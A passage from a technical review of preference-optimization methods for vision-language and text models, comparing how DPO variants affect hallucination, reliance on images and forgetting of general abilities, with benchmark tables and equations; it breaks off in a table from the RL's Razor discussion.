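It is less clear that ACPO works by preventing a collapse in the preferred answer's probability. Under DPO, the preferred answer's average reward rose at first, fell after about 1,000 steps and ended near +2. Huang and colleagues call this fall "Visual Anchor Collapse", but the preferred answers were still more likely than before training, because a reward of zero means no change from the reference model. Under ACPO, the average reward ended near +10 for preferred answers and about −20 for rejected ones, compared with about +2 and −25 under DPO.

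The POPE scores don't follow these rewards closely either. IPO barely changed the preferred answers' rewards, yet the 14-billion-parameter model scored almost two points higher on POPE with IPO than with DPO. If hallucination came mainly from losing probability on the preferred answers, DPO should have beaten IPO. These results fit better with harm from lowering the probability of the rejected answers too far, or with a problem that affects only some pairs and disappears in the average.

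Huang and colleagues also examined how much attention the models gave to the image. In their example, attention under DPO shifted towards earlier text as the answer grew longer, while ACPO kept it on the main objects. They report an average advantage of 4.66% for ACPO over the course of generation. But this evidence is largely a case study, and they acknowledge that the effect doesn't appear in every answer. The preference set of about 320,000 pairs is also private, which makes the results hard for others to check.

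### Reducing the weight of implausible answers

The method in *Dynamics Aware Preference Optimization*, called CW-DPO, weakens the push on a rejected answer when the model already gives it a low probability. If $\bar\ell(y^-)$ is the rejected answer's average log-probability per token, the weight is

$$w = \sigma\left(\frac{\bar\ell(y^-) - \ell_{\mathrm{floor}}}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\ell_{\mathrm{floor}}$ is a threshold and $\tau$ sets how gradually the weight changes around it. An answer far below the threshold has almost no effect on training, while a plausible mistake keeps nearly its full effect. CW-DPO also adds a penalty to the SFT stage, before preference training, that is meant to keep the model from becoming overconfident.

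The researchers tested it on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. GPT-4o wrote slightly altered captions to serve as the rejected answers. MMMU consists of university-level questions with images.

| Training | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 84.9% |
| SFT | 71.8% | 86.2% |
| DPO | 71.1% | 84.9% |
| OPA-DPO | 73.1% | 87.2% |
| CW-DPO | 74.6% | 89.6% |
| CW-DPO with a fixed weight | 73.6% | 88.3% |
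| CW-DPO without the modified SFT stage | 71.8% | 86.3% |

The modified SFT stage accounts for more of the gain than the changing weight does. Removing the stage lowered scores by 2.8 points on MMMU and 3.3 on MMBench, while keeping the weight constant lowered them by 1.0 and 1.3. These results suggest that less aggressive training can improve a model's scores on general benchmarks, but only a small part of the improvement comes from the change to the preference loss. The experiments measure caption quality and general ability, so they don't test whether CW-DPO reduces hallucination.

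### When the text gives the answer away

Even if the preferred answer becomes more likely, a model may learn to prefer it for reasons unrelated to the image. The DPO loss includes the image as input but doesn't require the model to use it. If preferred answers tend to be shorter, more cautious or more plausible, the model can lower the loss by learning that pattern. The reward models that recognised edited answers in POVID and RLHF-V had probably learned such shortcuts.

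The 2024 paper *mDPO* tested whether DPO uses the images in multimodal preference data by training with and without them. Removing the images made little difference to the results, which suggests that DPO had learned mostly from the text. *CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) found related evidence inside the model, where multimodal DPO aligned the representations of images and text poorly.

mDPO adds a second comparison to DPO, in which the answer stays the same and the image changes. Let $q$ be the question, $m$ the original image and $m'$ a crop that removes much of it. The extra term is

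$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid m, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid m', q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid m', q)}\right).$$

Both sides of the comparison contain the same answer, so the model can't use its wording to tell them apart and has to make the answer depend more on what the image shows. But like DPO, this term depends only on the gap between the two sides. Training could satisfy it by making the answer less likely with both images, as long as the fall is larger with the crop. mDPO therefore also includes an anchor, a term that pushes the preferred answer's reward with the original image above zero.

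*DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough comparison of DPO, mDPO and its own method on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The researchers trained the model with DPO and with their own method on 10,000 VLFeedback pairs, chosen the same way as mDPO's. Their mDPO figures are for reference only, so small differences from those figures mean little.

| Training | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench hallucination rate | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
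|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 51.0% | 54.7% | 57% |
| DPO | 34.5% | 55.1% | 49.0% | 65% |
| DA-DPO | 29.7% | 53.0% | 48.3% | 53% |
| mDPO | 24.5% | 52.4% | 35.7% | 54% |

mDPO reduced hallucination much more than DPO on all three tests, and its coverage stayed slightly above the original model's. The improvement therefore didn't come from mentioning fewer objects. The comparison has no general benchmark scores for mDPO. On the same pairs, DPO lowered LLaVA's score on GQA from 62.0 to 59.8, while DA-DPO reached 60.3.

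### Overfitting to easy pairs

In many preference pairs, the rejected answer is so obviously wrong that a model can reject it without examining the image closely. In the DA-DPO paper, Qiu and colleagues argue that models trained with DPO overfit to these easy pairs and learn too little from subtle mistakes.

They use two existing models to estimate how easy each pair is. CLIP measures how much better the preferred answer matches the image than the rejected one, and LLaVA measures how much more probable the preferred answer is. They convert both gaps to a scale from 0 to 1 and average them, giving more weight to the model that correctly identifies the preferred answer more often. They then multiply $\beta$ for that pair by 1 plus this average. With their base value of 0.2, $\beta$ ranges from 0.2 for the hardest pairs to 0.4 for the easiest.

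DA-DPO gives easy pairs less weight, as Qiu and colleagues describe, but only later in training. At the start, before a gap opens between the changes in log-probability of the preferred and rejected answers, the easiest pair has twice the weight of the hardest. As the gap grows, the easiest pair's weight falls faster, and it drops below the hardest pair's once the gap reaches about 4.4. The model therefore learns easy pairs quickly, after which they have little further effect on training.

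The main experiments use 180,000 pairs from BPO, a preference dataset in which the rejected answers either were generated from weakened images or contain errors inserted by a language model. SEED-Bench uses multiple-choice questions about images, and MME perception uses yes/no questions.

| Model and training | AMBER hallucination rate | POPE | GQA | SEED-Bench | MME perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
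| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4% | 85.8 | 62.0 | 66.1 | 1511 |
| with DPO | 35.7% | 84.3 | 45.3 | 57.8 | 1409 |
| with DA-DPO | 28.0% | 85.9 | 59.8 | 64.8 | 1407 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 33.9% | 86.9 | 63.0 | 67.5 | 1497 |
| with DPO | 45.7% | 86.0 | 60.9 | 53.5 | 1451 |
| with DA-DPO | 32.2% | 85.6 | 61.5 | 61.4 | 1474 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.4% | 87.2 | 59.6 | 75.8 | 1580 |
| with DPO | 59.0% | 86.1 | 55.0 | 73.7 | 1545 |
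| with DA-DPO | 51.8% | 86.0 | 59.2 | 75.6 | 1551 |

DA-DPO cut hallucination in all three models. It also recovered most of what DPO had lost on GQA and SEED-Bench, except on GQA with the 13-billion-parameter model, where it recovered only a little. It helped less on MME perception and raised none of these general scores above the original model's. Differences in training could explain part of the large GQA fall in the first group, because those DPO results come from a model that BPO's developers released. Qiu and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter DPO model themselves, so its 14-point fall on SEED-Bench is better evidence that DPO caused the loss.

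The evidence for overfitting is weaker than the evidence that the method works. On held-out pairs, the reward gap grew faster for easy pairs than for hard ones, but we would expect this from any successful training because easy pairs are easier to separate. Overfitting in the usual sense would make results on held-out pairs worse as training continued.

Qiu and colleagues also removed the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of the pairs and ran ordinary DPO on the rest. SEED-Bench scores were between 50.3 and 52.2, even lower than for the released DPO model. This is a problem for the explanation, because if easy pairs did most of the harm, removing them should have helped. Qiu and colleagues suggest that filtering also discards useful variety. DA-DPO may also work partly because a larger $\beta$ keeps the whole model closer to the reference model. A run with a larger fixed $\beta$ could test this.

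Qiu and colleagues also trained LLaVA separately on each quarter of the data, from hardest to easiest. With CLIP's estimates of difficulty, AMBER hallucination rates ranged only from 37.5% to 38.9%. With LLaVA's estimates, the second-easiest quarter gave the lowest rate, 30.5%, while the hardest gave 35.4%. Hard pairs are evidently not always the most useful. The researchers think some of the hardest pairs are mislabelled, with a correct answer marked as "rejected".

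### Training against altered images

Other methods create rejected answers that look reasonable but ignore what the image shows. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining*, begin by measuring how much an answer $y$ depends on the image:

$$\text{image information gain} = \log p(y \mid q, m) - \log p(y \mid q, m_{\text{blank}}),$$

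where $m_{\text{blank}}$ is an all-black image. An answer that is just as likely without the picture has a gain of zero. Their method, MBPO, uses 10,000 existing answers with a high gain as the preferred ones. It then makes small changes to each image, calculated to make the preferred answer less likely, and uses the model's answer to the altered image as the rejected one.

These changes produce more useful mistakes than random noise does. In one example, the researchers asked Qwen2-VL about the historical landmarks in a picture. With the calculated changes, it named the Colosseum and the Pantheon, which were wrong but plausible. With random noise, it said only that there was a castle, a vague answer that would be easy to reject.

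MBPO also uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 2,000 yes/no and multiple-choice questions with known answers. The table shows what each part contributes for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Training | Object HalBench hallucination rate | MM-Vet | MMStar | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 62.2 | 62.0 | 83.2 |
| Pairs made with random noise | 12.4% | 61.5 | 62.1 | 83.4 |
| Pairs made with calculated changes | 7.5% | 61.3 | 62.1 | 83.3 |
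| Questions with known answers | 9.1% | 63.0 | 63.0 | 83.4 |
| Both parts of MBPO | 6.4% | 64.4 | 63.0 | 83.1 |

The altered images reduced hallucination the most, but on their own they didn't improve general ability. The small gains on MM-Vet and on MMStar, a test of questions that require the image, appeared only when training included the questions with known answers. MMBench scores changed little in every case.

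Older preference data did little harm to this model either. When Liu, Xiong and colleagues trained it on BPO, its MMBench score rose from 83.2 to 83.5 and its MMStar score from 62.0 to 62.9, whereas Qiu and colleagues report large losses for LLaVA-1.5 with the same data. The benchmarks and training details differ, so we can't conclude that newer models are safe from such losses, but the comparison suggests that results on LLaVA-1.5 may not carry over to them.

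Automatically altering images can also produce bad labels, because a model may still answer correctly from a damaged picture. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization* similarly uses degraded inputs, but its loss is designed to be less sensitive to bad labels.

*Staying VIGILant* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, which leaves the image unaltered. During training, VIGIL runs the model a second time with the connections from text to image switched off, so the image is still in the input but the words of the answer can't draw on it. It then uses almost the same extra term as mDPO, with this "blind" run in place of the cropped image.

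A further factor, $1 - \tanh(|g|)$, scales the term, where $g$ is the difference in the preferred answer's log-probability between the normal and blind runs. When $g$ is zero, the term applies in full. When $g$ is 3, it applies at only 0.5% of its full strength. A long answer can reach that difference even if the image adds very little to each word, so the formula as written may switch the term off for many descriptions that need it. The factor also ignores the sign of $g$, so an answer that becomes much less likely when the model can use the image gets almost no correction.

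VIGIL still did well in tests. On the POPE subset with objects that commonly appear together, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 80.5 after SFT, 82.8 after DPO and 86.9 after VIGIL. General scores changed less. On MMBench, the model scored 70.5 after SFT, 71.2 after DPO and 72.5 after VIGIL. On MathVista, which tests mathematics with images, the scores were 48.2, 48.0 and 49.5 in the same order. The MMBench scores are well below the 83.2 that Liu, Xiong and colleagues measured for the same model without further training, so the two papers' results aren't directly comparable.

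The best evidence that VIGIL makes the model use the image more comes from grouping test questions by how much the model's prediction changes when the image is removed. VIGIL scored 89.2 and DPO 88.5 on questions where the prediction changed little, but 87.5 and 78.2 where it changed a lot. A general improvement in answer style would not produce such an uneven pattern. Although VIGIL included no training on locations, it also raised the model's score for locating described objects from 45.2% after SFT to 49.5%. DPO lowered this score slightly, to 44.8%.

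### Whether the two problems have been separated

The experiments show that fixes aimed at each problem can help, but don't cleanly separate the two problems. ACPO comes closest to isolating the effect of training against the rejected answer, because its comparison with DPO uses the same data. But a model wrote some of the rejected answers without seeing the image, so the trained model may be able to tell them from the preferred answers by the text alone. Huang and colleagues don't test how much the trained model's answers change when the image is missing.

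VIGIL has the opposite gap. Removing the blind comparison lowered its score on the random subset of POPE from 88.5 to 85.3, so the term matters. However, the term also raises the preferred answer's probability with the real image, so it could help by counteracting likelihood displacement as well as by making the model use the image more. Liu, Xiong and colleagues show that image information gain rises for preferred answers during their training, but they don't report it for ordinary DPO.

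mDPO's two additions offer a way to test the problems separately, since the anchor protects the preferred answer and the image comparison targets text shortcuts. Researchers could train the same model with neither addition, with each alone and with both, while tracking the preferred answer's probability with the real image and with a blank one. If displacement causes most of the hallucination, the anchor alone should remove most of it. If text shortcuts are the main cause, the model should keep hallucinating even when the preferred answer stays likely, until the image comparison is added.

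## Whether a small preference set causes forgetting

Developers may train a model on several hundred thousand instruction examples and then on only a few thousand preference pairs. The 1,400 corrections in the first RLHF-V dataset, for instance, all concern whether an answer matches an image. None covers writing code or discussing history, so if training damages those abilities, the data will not repair them. Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, raise the same concern about text-only models and note that earlier training stages use orders of magnitude more data.

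A small preference set therefore leaves earlier abilities unprotected, but training damages them only if it also moves the model's weights far enough in a direction that affects those abilities.

### How a preference pair affects unrelated answers

A model uses the same weights for every question. Let $g(x,y)$ be the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the change in the weights that most quickly makes answer $y$ to question $x$ more likely. One step of plain gradient descent on a DPO pair changes the log-probability of any other answer $y'$ to any other question $x'$ by roughly

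$$\eta\, w\; g(x',y') \cdot \big(g(x,y^+) - g(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $w$ is the pair's weight in training. The side effect disappears only if the two directions are perpendicular. A pair that favours a short image description over a long one, for example, will probably also shorten the model's answers to questions without images.

These side effects add up if the preference pairs keep shifting the model in the same direction. Suppose each update changes the log-probability of an unrelated good answer by 0.01. Over 600 updates, changes in random directions would mostly cancel, typically leaving a net change of $0.01 \times \sqrt{600} = 0.24$, which makes the answer about a quarter more or less likely. If every update lowered the log-probability, it would fall by 6, making the answer about 400 times less likely.

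DPO compares the trained model with the reference model only on the preferred and rejected answers, so the reference model does not necessarily prevent forgetting. *BAPO* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) also tracked the answer the model gave to each training question before preference training. The study trained Phi-3-mini, a text-only model with 3.8 billion parameters, on preferences for particular styles or subject areas. As DPO separated the preferred answers from the rejected ones, the model's original answers became less likely too.

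Lee and colleagues make the same criticism of RLHF, where it is only partly right. The RLHF penalty applies to whatever the model writes during training, so it can also cover the original answer, but only for the training questions. In vision-language models, *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that KL divergence on the current task indicates forgetting only when the old and new tasks are similar enough.

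A less likely original answer isn't necessarily a sign of forgetting. If users want concise replies, the model should become less likely to give its old, long ones. Lee and colleagues therefore also tested what happens when training protects the original answer $y_b$. Their method adds a penalty to the DPO loss whenever that answer becomes less likely than before:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BAPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + 5\max\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b \mid x)}\right).$$

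Halving the answer's probability adds a penalty of 3.5, while the DPO loss starts at only 0.69. Averaged over six style preferences, the model's score on an honesty test fell from 80.3 to 76.0 with DPO but was 80.6 with BAPO. On SIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, the score fell from 72.0 to 69.7 with DPO and to 71.6 with BAPO. Protecting answers to the training questions helped on other questions, which supports the proposed mechanism. But the average declines with DPO were mostly small, and its average score on the science and mathematics part of MMLU rose from 47.7 to 49.2.

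Yamamoto and Kawahara's *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), also on text-only models, gives a theoretical reason to expect little forgetting. The best model under the RLHF objective scores at least as well on it as the reference model, so its KL divergence from the reference model is at most the gain in reward divided by $\beta$. This bound is correct but loose. With a reward gain of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, it allows a divergence of 10, enough for the model to always give an answer that originally had a probability of 1 in 22,000. It also applies only to the training questions, and only at the optimum.

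### Four possible causes

People who blame forgetting on a small preference set may mean that the set contains few examples, that it covers few kinds of task, that training repeats it many times, or that each update is too large. These problems often occur together but call for different remedies.

A small set also means few updates. Training on 4,800 pairs for four passes in batches of 32 makes

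$$\frac{4{,}800 \times 4}{32} = 600$$

updates. A single pass over LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 instruction examples in batches of the same size would make about 20,800. The preference stage therefore has about 3% as many opportunities to change the weights, and developers usually give it a lower learning rate as well. If everything else stays the same, a smaller set should cause less forgetting.

If the developer keeps the number of updates fixed, a set half the size needs twice as many passes, and the model may start to memorise individual pairs. A claim about dataset size is therefore incomplete unless it includes whether the number of passes also changes.

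### Equal-sized sets with unequal losses

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, provide the clearest evidence that a smaller preference set can cause less forgetting. They trained the text-only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences. DPO on the full set lowered the model's average over five general benchmarks by 5.42 points, while DPO on a random 5% of the pairs lowered it by 1.08. The 5% sample still produced most of the improvement in ranking held-out answers, 7.00 points compared with 8.67 for the full set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also lost less on the general benchmarks with the smaller set, 0.70 points compared with 1.49.

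They then sorted the pairs by each of three features in turn, dividing them into five equal groups each time. They trained a separate Llama model on each group, so the number of pairs stayed the same and only their content changed.

The first feature is how strongly the reference model already leans towards one of the answers, based on the average log-probability per token. The score weights a lean towards the preferred answer three times as heavily as an equal lean towards the rejected one. The other features are the difference in length between the answers and how much the pair's vocabulary overlaps with that of general benchmarks. The table shows how many points each model lost on those benchmarks.

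| Group of pairs | Sorted by the model's existing lean | Sorted by length difference | Sorted by vocabulary overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Second | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1.43 |
| Third | 0.52 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Highest fifth | 3.48 | 2.19 | 0.85 |

The model lost almost nothing when trained on the fifth of pairs with the weakest lean and 3.48 points when trained on the fifth with the strongest. The strong-lean pairs also produced a smaller gain in preference learning, 1.75 points compared with 3.33. One reason may be that DPO initially gives every pair the same weight, including pairs that the model already ranks correctly. For those pairs, it keeps widening a gap that was wide enough before training. Kim and colleagues chose the three-to-one weighting after observing which pairs did more harm, so the result is somewhat less impressive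 than it looks.

Answer length affects the DPO loss because the margin is a sum over tokens. Suppose the preferred answer has 150 tokens and the rejected one 50, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.02. The preferred answer's total rises by 3 and the rejected one's by 1, so the margin grows by 2 before multiplying by $\beta$. This lowers the loss even though the model has learned nothing about which answer is better.

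Vocabulary overlap didn't predict forgetting, which hardly changed from the lowest fifth of overlap to the highest. Kim and colleagues had argued that pairs with familiar vocabulary would interfere more with existing abilities. Overlap did predict how much the model learned, with gains falling from 3.80 to 1.67 points as overlap rose.

Other text-only experiments suggest that a preference set's content matters more than its size. Lee and colleagues found that training Phi-3-mini to prefer answers in a literary domain hurt its science score more than training it to prefer academic ones. Training it to prefer concise answers hurt its humanities score more than training it to prefer friendly ones, but hurt its honesty less. With DPO, the standard deviation of MMLU social science scores across the six styles was 8.4 points.

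It is harder to show that broader data prevents forgetting. In *CapTrack* (2026), Thede, Winzeck and colleagues compared text-only models trained on legal data with models trained on the same amount of general data. With general data, some abilities suffered less and others more. But the legal mixtures already contained roughly half general data, so the experiment doesn't test a preference set devoted to a single kind of question.

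*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of text-only models, although these were trained with SFT or reinforcement learning on reasoning problems instead of preference training. Instruction-tuned models forgot little after a few passes over small reasoning datasets. Models trained on large but narrow sets of coding problems forgot much more. Large datasets covering several subjects caused low to moderate forgetting. These were existing models that differed in many ways, so the pattern is only suggestive, but we would expect the opposite if small datasets were the main cause of forgetting.

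### Repeated passes and step size

Najafi and Fyshe trained text-only models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters for five passes over about 73,500 preference pairs. With $\beta = 0.01$, a 360-million-parameter model trained with DPO beat its starting version in 71.8% of chat comparisons after one pass but only 53.2% after five. For a 1-billion-parameter model, this win rate fell from about 45% to 12%. Accuracy on ten general tasks could also decline by the fifth pass, so the later passes could reduce general ability without improving chat.

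The damage depended on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the 1-billion-parameter model reached a win rate of 51.4% late in training. The experiment can't separate the effect of repeating pairs from the effect of training longer, since every extra pass added thousands of updates. Training on five times as many new pairs might have done similar harm.

Najafi and Fyshe report that their own method, MMPO, is more stable. Its published code adds two terms, which simplify to one:

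$$-\log\left(e^{s^+} + e^{s^-}\right) - \log \sigma(s^+ - s^-) = -s^+.$$

Here $s^+$ is the log-probability of the preferred answer plus a term that stays constant during training, and $s^-$ is the corresponding sum for the rejected answer. $s^-$ cancels out, and $\beta$ affects only the constant. MMPO as coded is therefore SFT on the preferred answers, which explains why changing $\beta$ made so little difference.

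The experiment therefore compares DPO and SFT on the same preferred answers, and neither clearly preserves more general accuracy. The 135-million-parameter model's highest general accuracy was 34.4 with SFT and 33.1 with DPO, while the 8-billion-parameter model's was 56.4 with SFT and 59.2 with DPO. Thede and colleagues found a larger difference under matched training conditions, where DPO lowered their models' scores by an average of 2.7%, compared with 12.7% for instruction tuning.

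Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiments better isolate the effect of learning rate. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic texts about 265 stories and articles, which brought its accuracy on questions about them to 56.2%. They then trained the resulting model on 52,582 preference pairs, making one pass at each of several learning rates. The table gives the best accuracy during each pass and the accuracy at its end. The final column is for their own method, which reverses the preference when the rejected answer is factually correct and weights those pairs so that differences in style cancel out.

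| Learning rate | Standard DPO, best and final | Style-debiased DPO, best and final |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 52.8%, 47.0% | 56.6%, 50.6% |
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 56.0%, 54.6% | 59.2%, 58.0% |
| $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 56.5%, 56.3% | 58.0%, 57.2% |

The model lost 9 points of the knowledge it had just acquired when trained with standard DPO at the highest learning rate, but lost none at a quarter of that rate. Both runs used the same preference pairs and number of passes, so neither the small dataset nor repetition can explain the difference.

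Yamamoto and Kawahara argue that lowering the learning rate, stopping early and removing pairs are interchangeable, because each reduces the total size of the updates. Their results only partly support this. With standard DPO at the highest learning rate, keeping only the third of pairs whose rejected answer one judging method marked as wrong still left the model at 48.8%. A stricter filter that kept about an eighth of the data kept the model at 56.0%. The second result fits their claim, but the first shows that removing data doesn't reliably help.

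A very large preference set can evidently also cause forgetting if the model learns from it to avoid correct answers. In a second experiment, 85% of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the preferred ones only in style. Standard DPO on 387,287 pairs lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on facts that change over time from 88.5% to 73.8%, whereas style-debiased DPO raised it to 98.2%.

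On six general benchmarks, by contrast, the preference stage had almost no effect. Yamamoto and Kawahara report an average change of −0.008 after style-debiased DPO in the first experiment and −0.013 in the second. Even if these figures are fractions rather than percentage points, the losses are only 0.8 and 1.3 points. But half of the training data was general preference pairs added to prevent forgetting, and the experiments don't show how much they helped. The results show that preference training can preserve general abilities, but not that it would with a narrow set alone.

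### Evidence from multimodal models

Researchers were concerned about forgetting in multimodal models before most work on multimodal preference training. Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, fine-tuned LLaVA to name the object or handwritten digit in a picture, using one image dataset at a time. At first, this also improved its performance on other image datasets. As training continued over three passes through the data, the model began to ignore the question and give labels from its training set, sometimes even when the question listed different options.

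This was SFT, not preference training, so it shows that narrow training can cause forgetting but not how often DPO does. It is also weak evidence against small datasets, because one of the sets, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training images, about ten times as many examples as a typical small preference set. The image encoder stayed frozen, so the forgetting must have come from changes to the connector or the language model.

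*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports an even more extreme example, in which training Qwen3-VL only on robot movements lowered its POPE score from 88.87% to 0.04%. Random yes/no answers would score around 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary visual questions didn't prevent the collapse. However, robot control requires a completely different kind of output, while preference pairs usually contain the kinds of answer the model already gives.

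The strongest evidence against the small-dataset argument comes from *Multi-modal Preference Alignment Remedies Degradation of Visual Instruction Tuning on Language Models*. The researchers collected 5,084 questions about images, roughly half of them about scientific graphs. LLaVA-1.5-13B wrote four answers to each question, and Google's Gemini rated them. The highest-rated answer was preferred, and the rejected answer had to score at least 2 points lower. AlpacaEval, an earlier version of AlpacaEval 2, and MT-Bench both test chat without images.

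| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, before visual training | 6.57 | 81.4 | not applicable |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 5.99 | 79.3 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with SFT on Gemini's answers | 5.01 | 50.2 | 65.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with SFT on its own best answers | 6.22 | 74.9 | 67.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with DPO | 6.73 | 86.4 | 66.8 |

DPO on image questions more than restored the chat scores that visual instruction tuning had lowered. The only loss in the table was 0.6 points on MMBench. The DPO model still scored higher than LLaVA-1.5, by 6.63 to 5.92, when the researchers added an irrelevant photograph to every MT-Bench question. Thede and colleagues saw similar recoveries in text-only models. Instruction tuning lowered Llama's instruction-following score by 13.5%, and DPO afterwards reduced the loss to 1.7%.

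The learning rate for SFT was 4 × 10⁻⁴, eight times as high as for DPO, so the result doesn't show that DPO forgets less than SFT in general. The two SFT runs make a fairer comparison because they used the same questions and training settings. SFT on Gemini's answers lowered the MT-Bench score by almost a point, while SFT on LLaVA's own best answers raised it slightly. The source of the answers can explain that difference, but dataset size can't.

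It is also unclear how much of the recovery was due to the preferences. The researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, so that the labels carried no information on average, and DPO still raised the MT-Bench score from 5.99 to 6.26, over a third of the full gain. Some of this may be noise, since MT-Bench has only 160 questions and answers and the researchers ran each test once. A return to longer or more conversational replies could also raise the score without restoring any knowledge, because a language model grades the answers.

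The same paper contains the closest thing to a direct test of preference-set size in a multimodal model. The MT-Bench score rose as the researchers used more of the pairs, and it passed Vicuna's 6.57 with less than three quarters of them. Smaller sets helped less but didn't lower the score. The published settings imply batches of 128 and therefore only about 40 updates per pass, which may be one reason the training did so little harm. The researchers don't report how MMBench or other visual scores changed with set size.

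Comparisons between other multimodal experiments also suggest that the size of the preference set is not the main cause of forgetting. When Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6 on sets of 5,000 pairs from different sources, its LLaVA-Bench score fell by almost 9 points with one source and rose by almost 8 with another. LLaVA-1.5-13B had one of the largest losses, 14 points on SEED-Bench, after Qiu and colleagues trained it with DPO on a much larger set of 180,000 pairs.

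None of these experiments varies the size of the preference set while keeping the number of updates constant. A simple test would be to train one model for four passes over 4,800 pairs and another for one pass over 19,200 pairs from the same source. With batches of 32, both would receive 600 updates. If the first model forgot more, repetition of a small set would be the cause. Training a third model for one pass over the 4,800 pairs would show how much forgetting the extra updates cause.

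### How to measure forgetting

An average can hide a good deal of forgetting because new correct answers offset lost ones. Harmon and colleagues therefore compare a model's answers to each question before and after training, and count a question as forgotten if the model was right before and wrong afterwards.

Some of these changes are only luck. If a multiple-choice question has $k$ options and the model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, the share of all questions expected to go from right to wrong by chance is

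$$F_{\mathrm{chance}} = \frac{(1-a_{\mathrm{before}})(1-a_{\mathrm{after}})}{k-1},$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy. For example, a model might get 800 of 1,000 four-option questions right both before and after training, but lose 60 right answers and gain 60 others. Its average hasn't changed. Guessing explains about $0.2 \times 0.2 / 3 = 1.3\%$ of the questions, or 13 of the 60 losses, which leaves 47 that probably reflect a real change.

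The correction assumes that guesses before and after training are independent and that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. It also doesn't account for the random variation that arises when a model samples its answers, as Harmon and colleagues' models did. Running the untrained model twice would show how many answers change without training.

A model that answers wrongly may still have the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues examined individual answers and found that some models wrapped them in computer code or gave a number when the question asked for a letter. A test that can't parse such answers will count them as forgotten. The model has still become worse in practice, but a clearer prompt may recover the answer.

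*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) applies the item-by-item approach to text-only models trained with DPO several times with different objectives. For each held-out pair, it measures how much more likelihood per token the model assigns to the preferred answer than to the rejected one. This measure can reveal losses in particular groups of pairs and doesn't depend on answer format. But it uses fixed answers, so it can't show whether the answers the model generates have become worse.

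Whether an evaluation detects forgetting depends as much on which abilities it tests as on how it scores them. Thede and colleagues describe an 80-billion-parameter text-only Qwen model that was trained on legal data. Its scores on a knowledge test and an instruction-following test rose by less than 1%, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. DPO alone lowered some model families' multilingual scores by about 9%, although it largely preserved their factual knowledge.

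Most multimodal preference papers test hallucination and a few general visual abilities, which could miss this kind of loss. A fuller test would include questions without images and cover knowledge, mathematics and code as well as chat. It would also need to be run immediately before and after preference training, to exclude damage from visual instruction tuning.

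## Why training on the model's own answers causes less forgetting

In the LLaVA-1.5 experiment, SFT on Gemini's answers harmed chat ability far more than SFT on LLaVA's own. Since 2025, several papers have found the same pattern elsewhere and tried to explain it. Most compare SFT with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, so applying their results to DPO or RLHF is an extrapolation.

### The nearest way to solve a new task

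In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a text-only Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and trained a robot model to pick up a can. They compared SFT with GRPO, which makes the model's own answers more likely when they score above their group's average.

The researchers left out the KL penalty, trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. As the models improved at the new task, their scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed with GRPO but fell with SFT, most steeply after training on mathematics.

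One explanation is that forgetting grows with the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task's questions. A task usually has many good solutions, and training on the model's own answers tends to reach one close to the original model.

They illustrate this with pictures of handwritten digits, where any answer of the right parity counts as correct. For a picture of a 4, "0" is as good an answer as "4". Suppose the original model, $\pi_0$, often answers "7", which is wrong. Here are two trained models, $\pi$, that solve the task equally well:

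| | "4" | "0" | "7" | Accuracy | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0)$ | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\Vert\, \pi)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.891 | 0.099 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
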